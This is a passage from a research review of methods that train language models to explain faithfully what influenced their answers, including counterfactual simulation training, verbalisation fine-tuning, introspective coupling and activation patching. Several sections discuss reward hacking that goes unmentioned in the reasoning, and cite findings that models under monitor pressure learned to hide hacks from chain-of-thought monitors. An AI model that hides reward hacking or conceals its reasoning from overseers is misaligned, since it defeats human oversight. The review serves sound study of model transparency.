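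Generic counterfactuals are harder partly because the model has to explain itself without seeing what will change. Hase and Potts tested this by swapping the roles of the two questions, so that the cue appeared only in the counterfactual. The model had to describe how it would respond to a cue it had not seen. It learned to talk about cues, but it had to guess which one would appear. If it explained how it would treat an answer key and the counterfactual contained a professor's opinion, the explanation was useless to the simulator.

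CST mostly taught the model to state whether a suspicious phrase in its prompt changed its answer. This is narrower than learning a good general rule, which would help with many possible changes. Training on cues did not improve performance on generic counterfactuals, or vice versa.

### Rewriting compared with RL alone

Ryd worries that RL can't reinforce a statement the model never makes. Rewriting avoids this problem by adding the statement to the training data. On MMLU cues, CST with rewriting reached a G-mean of 78% after two hours, whereas RL that sampled eight answers per question without rewriting took more than ten hours to reach the same score. The claim that rewriting is five times more efficient is based on this result. Hase and Potts gave RL the kind of simulator that suited it best, so they did not bias the comparison in favour of rewriting.

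Rewriting also generalised better than RL, reaching a G-mean of 81% on cues kept out of training, while RL levelled off at about 67%. RL lengthened the reasoning from an average of 137 words to 187, but rewriting left it about the same length.

The advantage depends on knowing what a good explanation should contain. This is easy to specify for cues, and nearly all the rewrites succeed. For generic counterfactuals, no one can specify in advance which principle the reasoning should include, and only 70% to 80% of rewrites succeed after ten attempts. CST with cues is therefore a bit like explanation-consistency fine-tuning. In both, another process supplies the consistent text, but CST checks that text against the model's own answers.

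The weighting can also encourage the model to follow cues. Reasoning is usually "actively helpful" only when a cue has changed the answer, because the simulator can correctly predict "no change" without the reasoning. Giving extra weight to helpful reasoning therefore gives extra weight to answers that follow cues. Hase and Potts found that a weight of 5 kept the rate at which cues influenced answers roughly constant in large models, and that higher weights could raise it.

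### Verbalisation fine-tuning

An earlier method, verbalisation fine-tuning (VFT), teaches a model to admit the influence of cues before RL rewards it for following them. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Four of the five researchers had run the loan experiment, in which RL taught a model to base its decisions on nationality without ever mentioning it.

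The researchers started with questions where a cue had changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer without the model mentioning the cue. Claude 4 Sonnet took the reasoning Llama wrote when the cue was absent and made the smallest edits needed for it to acknowledge the cue and end with the answer the cue suggested. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on this edited reasoning for two kinds of cue, then used RL to reward the wrong answers that seven kinds of cue pointed to. This simulates reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way the designers did not intend.

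RL taught every version of the model to follow the cues almost all the time. The table gives averages for the five cues that VFT had not used. An undetected hack is an answer that follows the cue without mentioning it, so the rate of undetected hacks is (1 − rate of mentions) × rate of following the cue.

| Model before RL | Mentions of influential cues: before → after RL | Undetected hacks after RL |
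|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 8% → 11% | 88% |
| Llama after VFT | 43% → 94% | 6% |
| Llama trained to ignore cues | 4% → 1% | 99% |

The RL reward depended only on the final answer, so the rise from 43% to 94% suggests that RL will strengthen disclosure that already accompanies rewarded answers, even though it rarely creates it. Before RL, however, training the model to ignore cues left fewer undetected cases than VFT (2.5% against 6%). VFT helps when later training rewards the use of cues.

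By the end of RL, the VFT model mentioned the cue almost every time. Turpin and colleagues checked whether these mentions matched the cue's actual influence on the answers. They used balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, which is 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy rose from 68% to a peak of 77% during RL, then fell to 57%. Always mentioning the cue worked well in an environment where nearly every answer followed it, but would cause many false alarms elsewhere.

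The statements also became vaguer. Before RL, most of them named both the answer the cue favoured and the one the analysis supported. Afterwards, the model typically wrote only that it had a hint that the correct answer was, say, C. In CST's two-option questions, a reader who knows that the model followed a hint to A can infer that it would otherwise have answered B. An ordinary MMLU question has four options, so the reader would have to guess which of the other three the model would have chosen.

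In Hase and Potts's comparison on gpt-oss-120b, VFT raised the G-mean by 5 points and CST raised it by 27. The comparison favours CST somewhat, because it uses the kind of score that CST trains on. It also appears to omit VFT's RL stage, which produced more than half of the method's gain in Turpin and colleagues' experiment. Still, CST had better recall and fewer false alarms, so it did more than make the model report influences on its answers more often.

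### Mentioning a phrase exactly when it mattered

Cheah and colleagues do without a simulator. They insert a word or phrase into a question, see whether it changes the model's answer, and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Let I be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it did not, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 otherwise. Then

reward = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise.

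Suppose a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to help. If inserting "secretly" before "stayed late" changes the answer, for example to "to take credit", the explanation should mention the secrecy; otherwise, it should not.

The model answers first and then writes an explanation, and the RL loss covers only the explanation. The explanation can therefore only describe the answer, whereas the reasoning in CST comes before the answer and could help produce it.

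The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with two kinds of insertion. Random insertions were mostly single adverbs or adjectives, which a program placed where the grammar allowed. User-bias insertions were sentences such as "My teacher believes the answer is B" and always suggested a wrong answer. Cheah and colleagues balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the original model's answer. A model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would therefore average a reward of only 0.5.

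Phi-CCT, the metric used to evaluate the models, is the correlation between I and M over a whole dataset.

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion changed the answer | 40 | 10 |
| Insertion did not change the answer | 10 | 40 |

With two yes-or-no variables, the correlation is

Phi-CCT = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)],

where TP and FN count the influential insertions that the explanations mention and omit, and FP and TN do the same for the insertions that had no influence. This gives (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.6. The average reward in the same example is 0.8, as is the G-mean, so a Phi-CCT of 0.6 is better than it may sound to someone used to the other scales.

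### Detection without disclosure

Cheah and colleagues first tried SFT on a simpler task: answering "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an insertion changed the model's answer. The models learned to do this on familiar kinds of question. But when asked to explain their answers, they did not mention the influences they had learned to detect, and often made generic statements, such as that the word did not affect their decision.

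They conclude that SFT teaches detection but not disclosure. It is safer to limit that conclusion to SFT on examples without explanations, because the SFT examples contained only "Yes" or "No". VFT is also SFT, and it did teach disclosure, because its examples disclosed the influence of cues.

The main text reports the same user-bias test scores for the SFT and RL experiments, 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. The detailed results in the appendix show that these are the RL scores and that Qwen's SFT score was 0.592. The labels on Llama's two SFT rows seem to be swapped, because as labeled, each version did far better on the kind of insertion it wasn't trained on. Swapping them back gives Llama SFT scores of 0.623 on user bias and 0.667 on random words. The table uses these corrected values.

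| Model and insertion | SFT, detection: before → after | RL, disclosure: before → after | RL, disclosure on unfamiliar datasets: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | −0.01 → 0.67 | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.24 → 0.55 | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Llama, user bias | −0.01 → 0.62 | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen, user bias | −0.05 → 0.59 | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

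RL clearly worked on the training datasets. On unfamiliar datasets, the models trained on random words stayed near zero, so the paper's claim that the method generalises well to new datasets holds only for user bias, and mainly for Qwen. The paper also attributes Qwen's score of 0.691 for user bias on unfamiliar datasets to SFT, but that score came from RL. The best SFT score on unfamiliar datasets was 0.132.

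Training on one kind of insertion did little to improve scores on the other. In the main text, Llama trained on random words scored 0.178 on user bias, and Cheah and colleagues take this as a hint that it learned an abstract rule linking influence to disclosure. In the appendix, however, 0.178 is the score of the model trained on user bias and tested on random words, compared with 0.048 for the original model. The model trained on random words scored 0.057 on user bias, hardly better than the original's 0.038. If the appendix is right, these results don't support the argument that meaningless adverbs forced the model to learn something general. Qwen showed no convincing transfer in either direction.

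### A shortcut for user bias

A simple shortcut might explain much of this pattern. When the model explains its answer, both the answer and the teacher's suggestion are in its context. The suggestion is always wrong, so a model that gives the suggested answer has probably followed it. The model could get a good reward by mentioning the teacher whenever their answers match, even with no information about how it chose its own.

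This shortcut would carry over to new datasets, as Qwen's training on user bias did, but would not help with a random adverb, which doesn't suggest any answer. It might also explain why SFT did not generalise as well, since the detection task apparently did not show the model its own answer. Cheah and colleagues instead attribute the better generalisation of RL to training in natural language. They could test for the shortcut by applying it mechanically and comparing the resulting Phi-CCT with the model's. They could also train a second model that sees only the question, the suggestion and the answer. If it scored as well, the scores would not be evidence of privileged access.

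The check for mentions is also crude, as two of the printed examples show. In one, a program inserted "smilingly" into a sentence about a model posing for photographs, and Qwen's answer changed from yes to maybe. Before training, Qwen explained that the sentence introduced "the idea of smiling", which the other sentence did not mention. This explanation got no reward, presumably because the check looked for the word "smilingly". A version of Qwen trained on user bias gave nearly the same reason but quoted the exact word, and it got full reward.

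In the other example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and one of the options contains the word "tutorially". Llama's answer changed to the option saying that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. After training, its explanation mentioned "tutorially" and got full reward, but it also argued that Remy would go ahead without worrying about accuracy, which contradicts the answer. An explanation can mention an influential word without saying what the word did, or even supporting the option the model chose. CST's simulator is a stricter test because it has to use the reasoning to predict an answer.

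Cheah and colleagues looked for two other ways of gaming the reward. The models did not copy more of the prompt when they correctly mentioned an insertion, but their explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. A shorter explanation is less likely to mention an irrelevant word by accident. It also leaves out context that a human reader might need, which Cheah and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback.

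### Labels from an older model

Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed the initial model's answers and kept these labels throughout training. They warn that the labels can become outdated. For example, inserting "secretly" might change the initial model's answer about Jordan, while the partly trained model answers "to take credit" with or without the word. A faithful explanation should then no longer mention the secrecy, but it must still do so to earn the reward.

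The gains could also come from changes in the model's answers. The loss covers only the explanations, but the same parameters produce the answers. If insertions start to affect the answers in ways that match the old labels, Phi-CCT may rise without any improvement in how the model describes itself. Cheah and colleagues did not measure how much the answers changed. They also describe the evaluation in two ways, once as using the trained model's decisions and once as using the original model's. In the second case, a high score would mean that the trained model accurately describes what influenced the original model.

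They recommend recomputing the labels at every step, which takes more computation. CST recomputes them once per round and also trains on many of the model's own answers to the counterfactuals to keep those answers stable.

### Should developers reward reasoning at all?

Developers read a model's reasoning, or have other models read it, to catch misbehaviour. Rewarding what the model writes there could make the reasoning less useful for this purpose, because the model can get a higher reward by changing what it writes while still behaving in the same way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that does not. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports a worry among researchers that changes in training could easily destroy this advantage.

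Turpin and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which models, under enough training pressure from a monitor that read their reasoning, learned to hide their reward hacking instead of giving it up. Turpin and colleagues therefore advise against training directly against such a monitor. OpenAI takes a similar position on RL in guidelines it published on September 29, 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that, under these guidelines, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

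CST's simulator is an automated grader that reads the reasoning, so CST seems to conflict with this advice. The default version for cues is closer to repeated fine-tuning on selected text than to ordinary RL, but the selection still depends on the content of the reasoning. Hase and Potts present CST as promising for monitoring but do not answer this objection in their paper.

CST can reasonably be defended on the grounds that its incentives differ from those in the experiments by Baker and colleagues. In those experiments, admitting to a hack reduced the model's reward, which gave it an incentive to hide the hack. CST instead rewards the model for admitting a cue's influence and reduces its reward for hiding it. The improvements on unfamiliar cues and datasets are also evidence against the idea that any reward on reasoning makes it less informative.

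But these tests cover only influences much like the ones in training. CST might make a model more likely to mention hints from professors, yet no more likely, or even less likely, to reveal a plan that no counterfactual tests. Hase and Potts accept that their cues are artificial and that neither kind of counterfactual represents a specific threat. They could run a monitor on an unrelated kind of misbehaviour before and after CST. If the monitor detected less of it after CST, that would support the objection, even if the G-mean on cues had risen.

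OpenAI found that graders had accidentally scored the reasoning in some of the RL training for recent models, and presented evidence that this had not damaged monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. This is mildly reassuring, but accidental grading in some training runs probably puts less pressure on the reasoning than a method that deliberately selects and rewrites it.

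VFT avoids the conflict by using SFT before RL and then rewarding only the answers. The model's admissions still became less informative during RL, so this did not fully protect the reasoning. Another option is to reward only an explanation that the model writes after its answer, as Cheah and colleagues do. Their models answered without reasoning first, so the experiment can't show whether training the explanation would also change what a model writes in its reasoning.

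## Training explanations while holding answers steady

The labels that Cheah and colleagues used can go out of date as training changes a model's answers, and updating them takes a lot of compute. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used less compute by keeping the original labels and adding a loss that discourages the answers from changing. Some answers changed anyway, and the trained models' explanations fitted the new answers better than the old ones that the labels described.

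### How explanation labels go stale

The explanations in this work are short and follow a template. Each input contains a cue, such as the line "Hint: A" in a multiple-choice question. The model has to say whether its answer would change without the cue and, if so, what the new answer would be. Guo and colleagues made the labels by running the original model on each input with and without the cue.

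Suppose the original model answers A to a question with a hint and B without it. The label is then that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If training leads the model to answer B with or without the hint, the accurate explanation is that removing the hint would not change its answer, but the model is still trained to predict a change.

Training a model only on explanations can also change its answers. When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B this way, it kept both of its original answers, with and without the hint, on only about 54% of questions. Most of the changes came in the first 1,000 steps, and almost all were in the hinted answers. One plausible reason is that every label ends with the answer the model gives without the hint, so learning the labels could make that answer more likely on hinted questions.

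### An explanation loss and a drift penalty

Guo and colleagues' objective has two terms:

loss = explanation loss + λ × drift penalty

explanation loss = average of −log P(label | question about the cue)

drift penalty = average of KL(original model's answers ‖ current model's answers)

The explanation loss is the usual SFT loss, known as cross-entropy. The drift penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single input it is

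KL = Σ p(y) × log [p(y) / q(y)], summed over the possible answers y,

where p(y) is the probability that the original model gives to answer y and q(y) is the current model's. Suppose the original model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. If the current model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is about 0.09 with natural logarithms. If it reverses the original probabilities, the penalty is about 0.83. It is zero only if the two models give the same probabilities.

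The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for drift relative to the penalty for a bad explanation. In the main experiments, which used a λ of 1, Qwen3 8B kept both original answers on about 86% of questions during training.

The first term in the schematic objective is a rule loss, with reference explanations computed from the original model's behaviour. The second term replaces the answer loss and uses the original model's answers as its reference, whether right or wrong. Neither term compares the current model's explanations with its current answers, so the objective has no consistency loss.

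### Comparing explanations with old and new answers

Guo and colleagues ran the trained model on new inputs with and without the cue, and used its answers to make a second set of labels. They then scored its explanations against both the original labels and the new ones. An explanation counts as a match only if it correctly states both whether the answer would change without the cue and what it would be. Guo and colleagues call it "introspective coupling" when the explanations match the new labels more often than the original ones.

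They trained a separate model for each of three tasks:

- Hint-MMLU adds a line such as "Hint: A" to four-option exam questions. The model has to explain whether it follows the hint.
- AITA uses stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The model judges the person, and the cue is an instruction placed before the story.
- The refusal task mixes harmless requests that models tend to refuse with harmful ones that they should refuse. The cue gives the user a role, such as a sex-education teacher or an assistant in a children's homework program. A second model judges whether the reply refuses or complies.

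The purpose of the AITA cue isn't entirely clear. The main text describes a prompt that frames the story in the first or third person, to see whether the model flatters the person telling it, but the appendix prints a single instruction to read the post and decide whether the person is in the wrong. Removing that instruction would be a much weaker test of flattery.

The refusal task has a different weakness. Adding or removing the role rarely made the original model switch from complying to refusing, so there were hardly any examples of that switch, and the trained model never learned to predict it.

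On all three tasks, the explanations matched current behaviour more often than original behaviour. The table shows how often they matched current behaviour on inputs where the two sets of labels differed.

| Task | Possible answers | Explanation sides with current behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Hint-MMLU | A, B, C or D | 79% |
| AITA | At fault or not | 82% |
| Refusal | Refuse or comply | 63% |

A hypothetical set of 100 Hint-MMLU questions shows what the 79% means. Suppose the original and current labels agree on 80 questions, and the model explains 72 of those correctly, which adds 72 to both scores. On the other 20, the explanations fit the current labels 79% of the time, or 15.8 times on average, and the original labels the remaining 4.2 times. The score is therefore 87.8% against the current labels and 76.2% against the original ones, a gap of 11.6 points. This calculation assumes that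 every explanation on those 20 questions fits one set of labels or the other, but a real explanation could fit neither.

Even the 63% on refusals is notable, because if a model had simply memorised its training labels, its explanations would usually match the original behaviour. When Guo and colleagues set λ to 0, the explanations instead fitted the original model's answers better than the current ones.

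Training might have made the first model's behaviour easier for any model to explain. To check this, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen3 8B on the first model's new answers and the labels made from them. The copy's explanations matched the first model's behaviour 78.5% of the time. The first model's explanations had matched the original model's behaviour equally often, so the new behaviour was no easier to learn. The first model explained its own current behaviour better than the copy did, although only the copy had trained on labels for it. This looks like the privileged access hypothesized in an earlier paper from the same group, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025).

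The copy also drifted during training, and its explanations matched its own answers better than they matched the answers of the model it was supposed to describe. Guo and colleagues found the same effect on Hint-MMLU in Llama 3.1 8B, two other sizes of Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b. Without explanation training, Qwen3 8B gave correct explanations only 14% to 18% of the time, even with worked examples in the prompt, so the models did not already have this ability.

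### When the effect appears

Guo and colleagues varied λ over five orders of magnitude on Hint-MMLU. The effect appeared once λ reached about 0.005 and stayed about the same size at higher values. At roughly the same threshold, the model started keeping many more of its original answers. The researchers therefore proposed that the effect depends on the labels matching the model's current behaviour throughout training.

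A small λ lets the answers move away from both the original model and the labels, so this experiment can't show which distance matters. In a second experiment, the labels were rewritten at every training step. A chosen share of them described the model's current behaviour, and the rest gave a random wrong answer. The explanations fitted the current behaviour best when at least 70% of the labels agreed with it. At 60% or below, the explanations described both the current and the original behaviour poorly. The model kept only about half of its original answers whatever the share, so closeness to the original model could not explain the difference.

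The 70% figure needs some caution. Above that threshold, most of the labels in this experiment describe the model's current behaviour, so we would expect the explanations to do so too. The experiment mainly tests how many random errors the training tolerates. Guo and colleagues also had to use five times their usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. At the usual rate, even many wrong labels did little damage.

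#### Labels from another model

Labels can also come from a different model. Guo and colleagues replaced some or all of Qwen's labels with labels that described Llama 3.1 8B, while still penalising departures from Qwen's original answers. The correct explanations for the two models agree on only 53% of questions. With every mixture, including Llama's labels alone, the trained Qwen's explanations matched its own behaviour after training better than they matched the behaviour of either original model.

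This would be useful because developers could make one set of labels and reuse it for similar models. It also casts some doubt on the 70% threshold. The trained Qwen kept about 80% of its original answers. If both percentages apply to the same questions, its agreement with Llama's labels could have reached at most 53% + 20% = 73%, and only if every changed answer switched to match Llama's label. If too few of them did, agreement stayed below 70% even though the effect appeared.

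#### Evidence against the hypothesis

In their conference abstract, Guo and colleagues write that the effect occurs "only when" the labels stay similar enough to the model's behaviour. Their learning-rate experiment is hard to reconcile with that claim. At a rate of 0.000005, half their usual rate, there was no effect. As they raised the rate to 0.0001, the model's answers moved much further from the answers the labels described, but the gap between the two scores grew.

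Some of that growth may occur simply because the two sets of labels differ on more questions. If they differed on 40 questions in 100 instead of 20, explanations that matched current behaviour on 79% of those questions would produce a gap of 23.2 points instead of 11.6. A larger gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become better at describing its own behaviour. At high learning rates, its explanations became less accurate against both sets of labels, though more slowly against the current ones. But if the hypothesis were right, the gap should have shrunk or disappeared, and it did not.

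Training with adapters instead of changing all the parameters also gave a result that was hard to explain. An adapter's rank determines how many parameters it has. With ranks up to 80, there was no gap or a slightly negative one. A positive gap appeared at 96 and widened up to 256, the highest rank tested. The answers drifted less with adapters than with full training, so the low-rank models should have been good candidates to show a positive gap. Guo and colleagues accept that staying close to the labels does not fully explain the effect. They suggest that a high learning rate may push the model to produce explanations through the mechanisms it already uses for answers, but they did not test this.

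*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) tested for the same effect in a task involving signals from a model's own neurons and found less of it. The trained model's predictions slightly favoured the old signals over the current ones. One suggested reason is that this task is unlike the text models are first trained on, whereas Guo and colleagues' tasks are in ordinary language. A drift penalty did help keep the neuron values from changing.

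### Answers changed by other training

Developers rarely train a model on explanations alone, so Guo and colleagues also trained the model to change its answers, without supplying explanations for the new behaviour.

The cleanest test used nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen", with four invented words as the options. The model learned the supposedly correct answers to many such questions, while its explanation training covered only Hint-MMLU. Afterwards, it correctly explained how hints affected its answers to the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time. A second model, given the same explanation training but no nonsense questions, explained the first model's behaviour no better than chance.

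On nonsense questions that had appeared in neither kind of training, the score was 79.8%. A model that always predicted its answer would change without the hint, and picked one of the other three options at random, would score only about 25%. The model followed almost every hint, and its answers without the hint were spread almost evenly over the four options, so always predicting a change would be right about three times in four. But the model also had to name the answer it would give without the hint.

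The model must therefore have been able to reproduce its own arbitrary choices. It could do so easily by answering the question again while ignoring the hint. This may also explain much of the main result. If the model uses its ordinary question-answering process to work out what it would answer without the hint, its explanations will reflect any change in that process, even though the labels are old. It would not need to examine why it follows hints.

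They also tried four more realistic kinds of training. For Hint-MMLU, they added real conversations with chatbots or unusually warm replies, which tend to make models more sycophantic. For refusals, they added ordinary web text or examples of blunt refusals. The answers drifted in all four cases despite the penalty, and the explanations again fitted the new behaviour better than the old. The explanations also fitted the new behaviour better than those from a model without the extra training did.

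A developer might use this to notice that a model has become more sycophantic without making new labels. However, the training may weaken the model's other abilities. In the two combinations that Guo and colleagues checked, most benchmark scores changed by only a few points, but the model trained on refusals and web text dropped 6.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and about 5 on GSM8K.

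Each model still trained on explanations of only one kind of cue, and the researchers knew in advance which phrase to remove. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid such planted cues. They had a second model search ordinary conversations for odd behaviour and test possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the second model renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

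Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict whether edits like this would change their behaviour. Both improved on new cases and on hinted questions, which this training had not included. Guo and colleagues did not test transfer this broad. But training the models to write their own explanations gave mixed results. On new cases, the explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because they often contained specific predictions that were wrong. A model that learns to fill in "would" or "would not" correctly may still explain its behaviour poorly when it has to find the cause itself.

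### Looking inside with activation patching

Outputs alone can't show that an answer and its explanation come from the same computation. Parcalabescu and Frank argued this, and *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues it for self-explanations in particular. Guo and colleagues therefore also changed the model's activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer for each token.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with three runs:

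1. The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it would complete with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations.
2. The model reads "The Colosseum is in" and favours "Rome".
3. The model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one of its activations with the saved one from the same layer and position.

If the model now leans towards "Paris", the replaced activation carried information about the landmark. If nothing changes, that information was elsewhere. The two prompts should be as similar as possible. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a well-chosen pair lets the researcher change one fact while holding others, such as the language of the prompt, fixed.

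Guo and colleagues paired Hint-MMLU questions that had the same hint. Removing it changed the model's answer to one question but not to the other. They copied activations between the two questions while the model was answering, and again while it was explaining. The explanation prompt contains the original question, so they could replace the activation at the same layer and token in both cases. They measured the effect as

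shift = (patched score − target score) / (source score − target score),

where each score is a logit, the raw number that a model turns into a probability. The source is the run that supplies the activation and the target is the run that receives it. If the source score is 10, the target score is 2 and the patched score is 5.2, the shift is 0.4. A shift of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully reproduced the source.

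Each combination of layer and token has one average shift for the answer and one for the explanation. If the two tasks share activations, wherever a patch strongly affects the answer, it should also strongly affect the explanation.

| Qwen3 8B | Correlation between shifts in answers and in explanations |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.20 |
| Explanation training without the drift penalty | 0.527 |
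| Explanation training with the drift penalty | 0.89 |

This is stronger evidence than any match between outputs, because the researchers changed the model's internal state and both outputs changed as a result. It makes it unlikely that the trained model retrieves memorised explanations unrelated to how it answers. It also fits Atkinson and colleagues' finding that models that accurately reported numerical weights used more of the same parts for choices and reports.

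### What shared activations prove

The correlation shows that the same places in the network matter for both tasks, but not that both tasks use the same information there. An activation is a long list of numbers that can carry several facts at once, and each patch replaced the whole list at one layer and token. The answer might depend on one fact and the explanation on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this among the main risks of patching, along with putting the network into states it would never reach by itself. Patching smaller components, or the connections between them, would give a more precise test.

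Both tasks also begin with the same text, and the model has to read the question to do either. A model that explained itself by answering the question a second time would probably show a high correlation. The original model's 0.20 is weak evidence that shared text alone doesn't produce a high correlation, because that model could barely do the explanation task, and its explanations may have contained little for a patch to move in a consistent direction. The model trained without the drift penalty is a better comparison because it had learned to explain the original model's behaviour fairly well. Its lower correlation supports the idea that the penalty leads to more sharing.

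Guo and colleagues' second patching test gave less clear results. The 0.89 correlation is for the answer with the hint, but the explanation is also about the answer without it. When they used the answer without the hint instead, the correlation appeared only when they copied activations from a question where the hint mattered into one where it didn't, and not the other way around. The largest shifts were about 0.2, compared with 0.4 in the main test. This version is noisier because the two prompts no longer share the tokens being patched, but Guo and colleagues have no explanation for the difference between directions.

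Patching results also apply only to the prompts researchers test, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress. These patches tracked whether a one-line hint mattered in a multiple-choice question, so they provide no evidence about whether the model would use shared activations to explain why it refused a request.

An answer and an explanation can share activations without the answer depending on the explanation. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* sets a higher goal, that changing what a model states about itself should change its behaviour, and vice versa. Guo and colleagues patched the question text, which comes before both the answer and the explanation. Their result is what one would expect if both had a common cause, as in Cahlik and colleagues' shared reasoning sequence.

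Guo and colleagues use "introspection" only for explanations that match the model's own outputs. They do not claim that models have "metacognitive awareness or complete access to all internal computations". A model would count as introspective in their sense if it silently answered the question again without the hint and reported whether the result differed.

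## Testing whether the statement draws on the model's own computation

Guo and colleagues trained a model on text and then examined its activations. Researchers can also apply a training loss directly to the activations, hoping that the model's statements will then reflect what it has computed. Another approach is to test, without looking inside the network, whether a model describes itself better than a second model describes it from the same evidence.

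### A loss on hidden states

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained small language models on sequences that each contain a problem, a rationale in words, and a short claim, such as that a proof is valid. A program such as a theorem prover or a Go engine supplied the correct verdict.

As a model reads or writes the rationale, it computes hidden states, the activations that pass from one layer to the next. Ananthula and Kumarappan average these over the rationale and feed the result to a simple linear classifier, the "consistency head", which has to predict the program's verdict. The full loss is

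loss = language loss + λ₁ × claim loss + λ₂ × head loss.

The language loss trains the model to predict the next token, the claim loss penalises wrong claims, and the head loss penalises wrong predictions by the classifier. Ananthula and Kumarappan call the head loss a consistency loss, but unlike the consistency loss in the schematic objective, it compares hidden states with an outside verdict.

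Information is decodable if a classifier can read it from a model's hidden states, but it affects what the model writes only if changing it would change the text. For example, a classifier might learn to read the length of a proof from the hidden states even if length had no effect on what the model wrote about the proof.

### Proofs, Go positions and programs

The theorem-proving experiment used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Each of the 1,000 training examples contained a theorem, a proof, a rationale and Lean's verdict. With the head loss, GPT-2's consistency head predicted the verdict correctly 100% of the time. Without it, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

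Ananthula and Kumarappan then swapped the rationales. For instance, they paired a valid proof of "p and q" with the rationale that proving p alone does not prove both. A head trained on the rationale's hidden states gave the verdict that matched the rationale every time, even though that verdict was wrong for the proof, while a head trained on the proof's hidden states gave the verdict that matched the proof.

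The result is clear, but the task was easy. The researchers supplied the rationales from small sets of paraphrases, so the head only had to learn which sentences meant "valid" and which meant "invalid". Its success shows that the hidden states encode what the rationale means, but not that the model or anyone else arrived at the rationale by examining the proof.

The comparison with untrained heads is also a problem. In the Go experiment, the head had to place a position in one of ten bands of winning probability, and the head loss raised its accuracy from 25.1% to 81.1%. But the head that scored 25.1% was untrained, so its low score doesn't show that the information was missing. Two of the ten bands contain 56% of the positions, so always guessing the more common one would score at least about 28%. A fairer baseline would train a new classifier on the hidden states of the finished comparison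 model. An untrained head would also produce the scores near 50% in the Lean experiment.

The code experiment shows most clearly that training can make properties easier to decode without improving what the model writes. The model read a short program, wrote an explanation, and labelled 12 properties of the program, such as its running time. The head loss raised the average decoding score over these properties from 28.6% to 98.6% but did not improve the explanations. Given selection sort, whose running time grows with the square of the list's length, the model labelled the running time correctly but wrote that the program "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass". In a follow-up experiment, its explanations gave the right running time about 18% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three options.

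Increasing the weight of the head loss from 1 to 10,000 made no difference. The head became almost perfect during the first pass through the data, so its loss stayed near zero even when multiplied by the larger weight. The head loss also doesn't depend on which words the model writes, so it doesn't directly train the model to write true statements.

Ananthula and Kumarappan acknowledge a large caveat, which is that they deliberately trained the model on explanations that belonged to other programs. The language loss therefore rewarded the model for describing the wrong algorithm, which may also be why it did worse than guessing on running times. The experiment shows that a model can produce false text despite near-perfect decodability, so decodability does not prove faithfulness. It provides little evidence about how often this would happen if the training explanations were correct.

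### Evidence that comes too early

In the fact-checking dataset FEVER, a model reads written evidence and a claim, then labels the claim as supported, refuted or unsettled. In a small network trained from scratch, a head that averaged hidden states over the whole sequence was right 99% of the time, compared with 44% for a head that used only the hidden states over the evidence.

Ananthula and Kumarappan interpret this as a shortcut, in which the wording of a claim reveals its label. Their swap test makes that hard to believe for this network. When they kept the claim and replaced the evidence, the whole-sequence head gave the label that fitted the new evidence 97% of the time, which it could not have done from the claim's wording alone. The pretrained GPT-2 is more likely to use the shortcut, since its whole-sequence head scored about 84% and kept the original label more often.

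The 44% may have a simpler cause. These models process text from left to right, so if the evidence comes before the claim, as the task description suggests, the hidden states over the evidence can't contain any information about the claim. The head then has to predict whether the evidence supports the claim without access to the claim itself. Putting the claim first would test this.

### Interventions that shifted the claim

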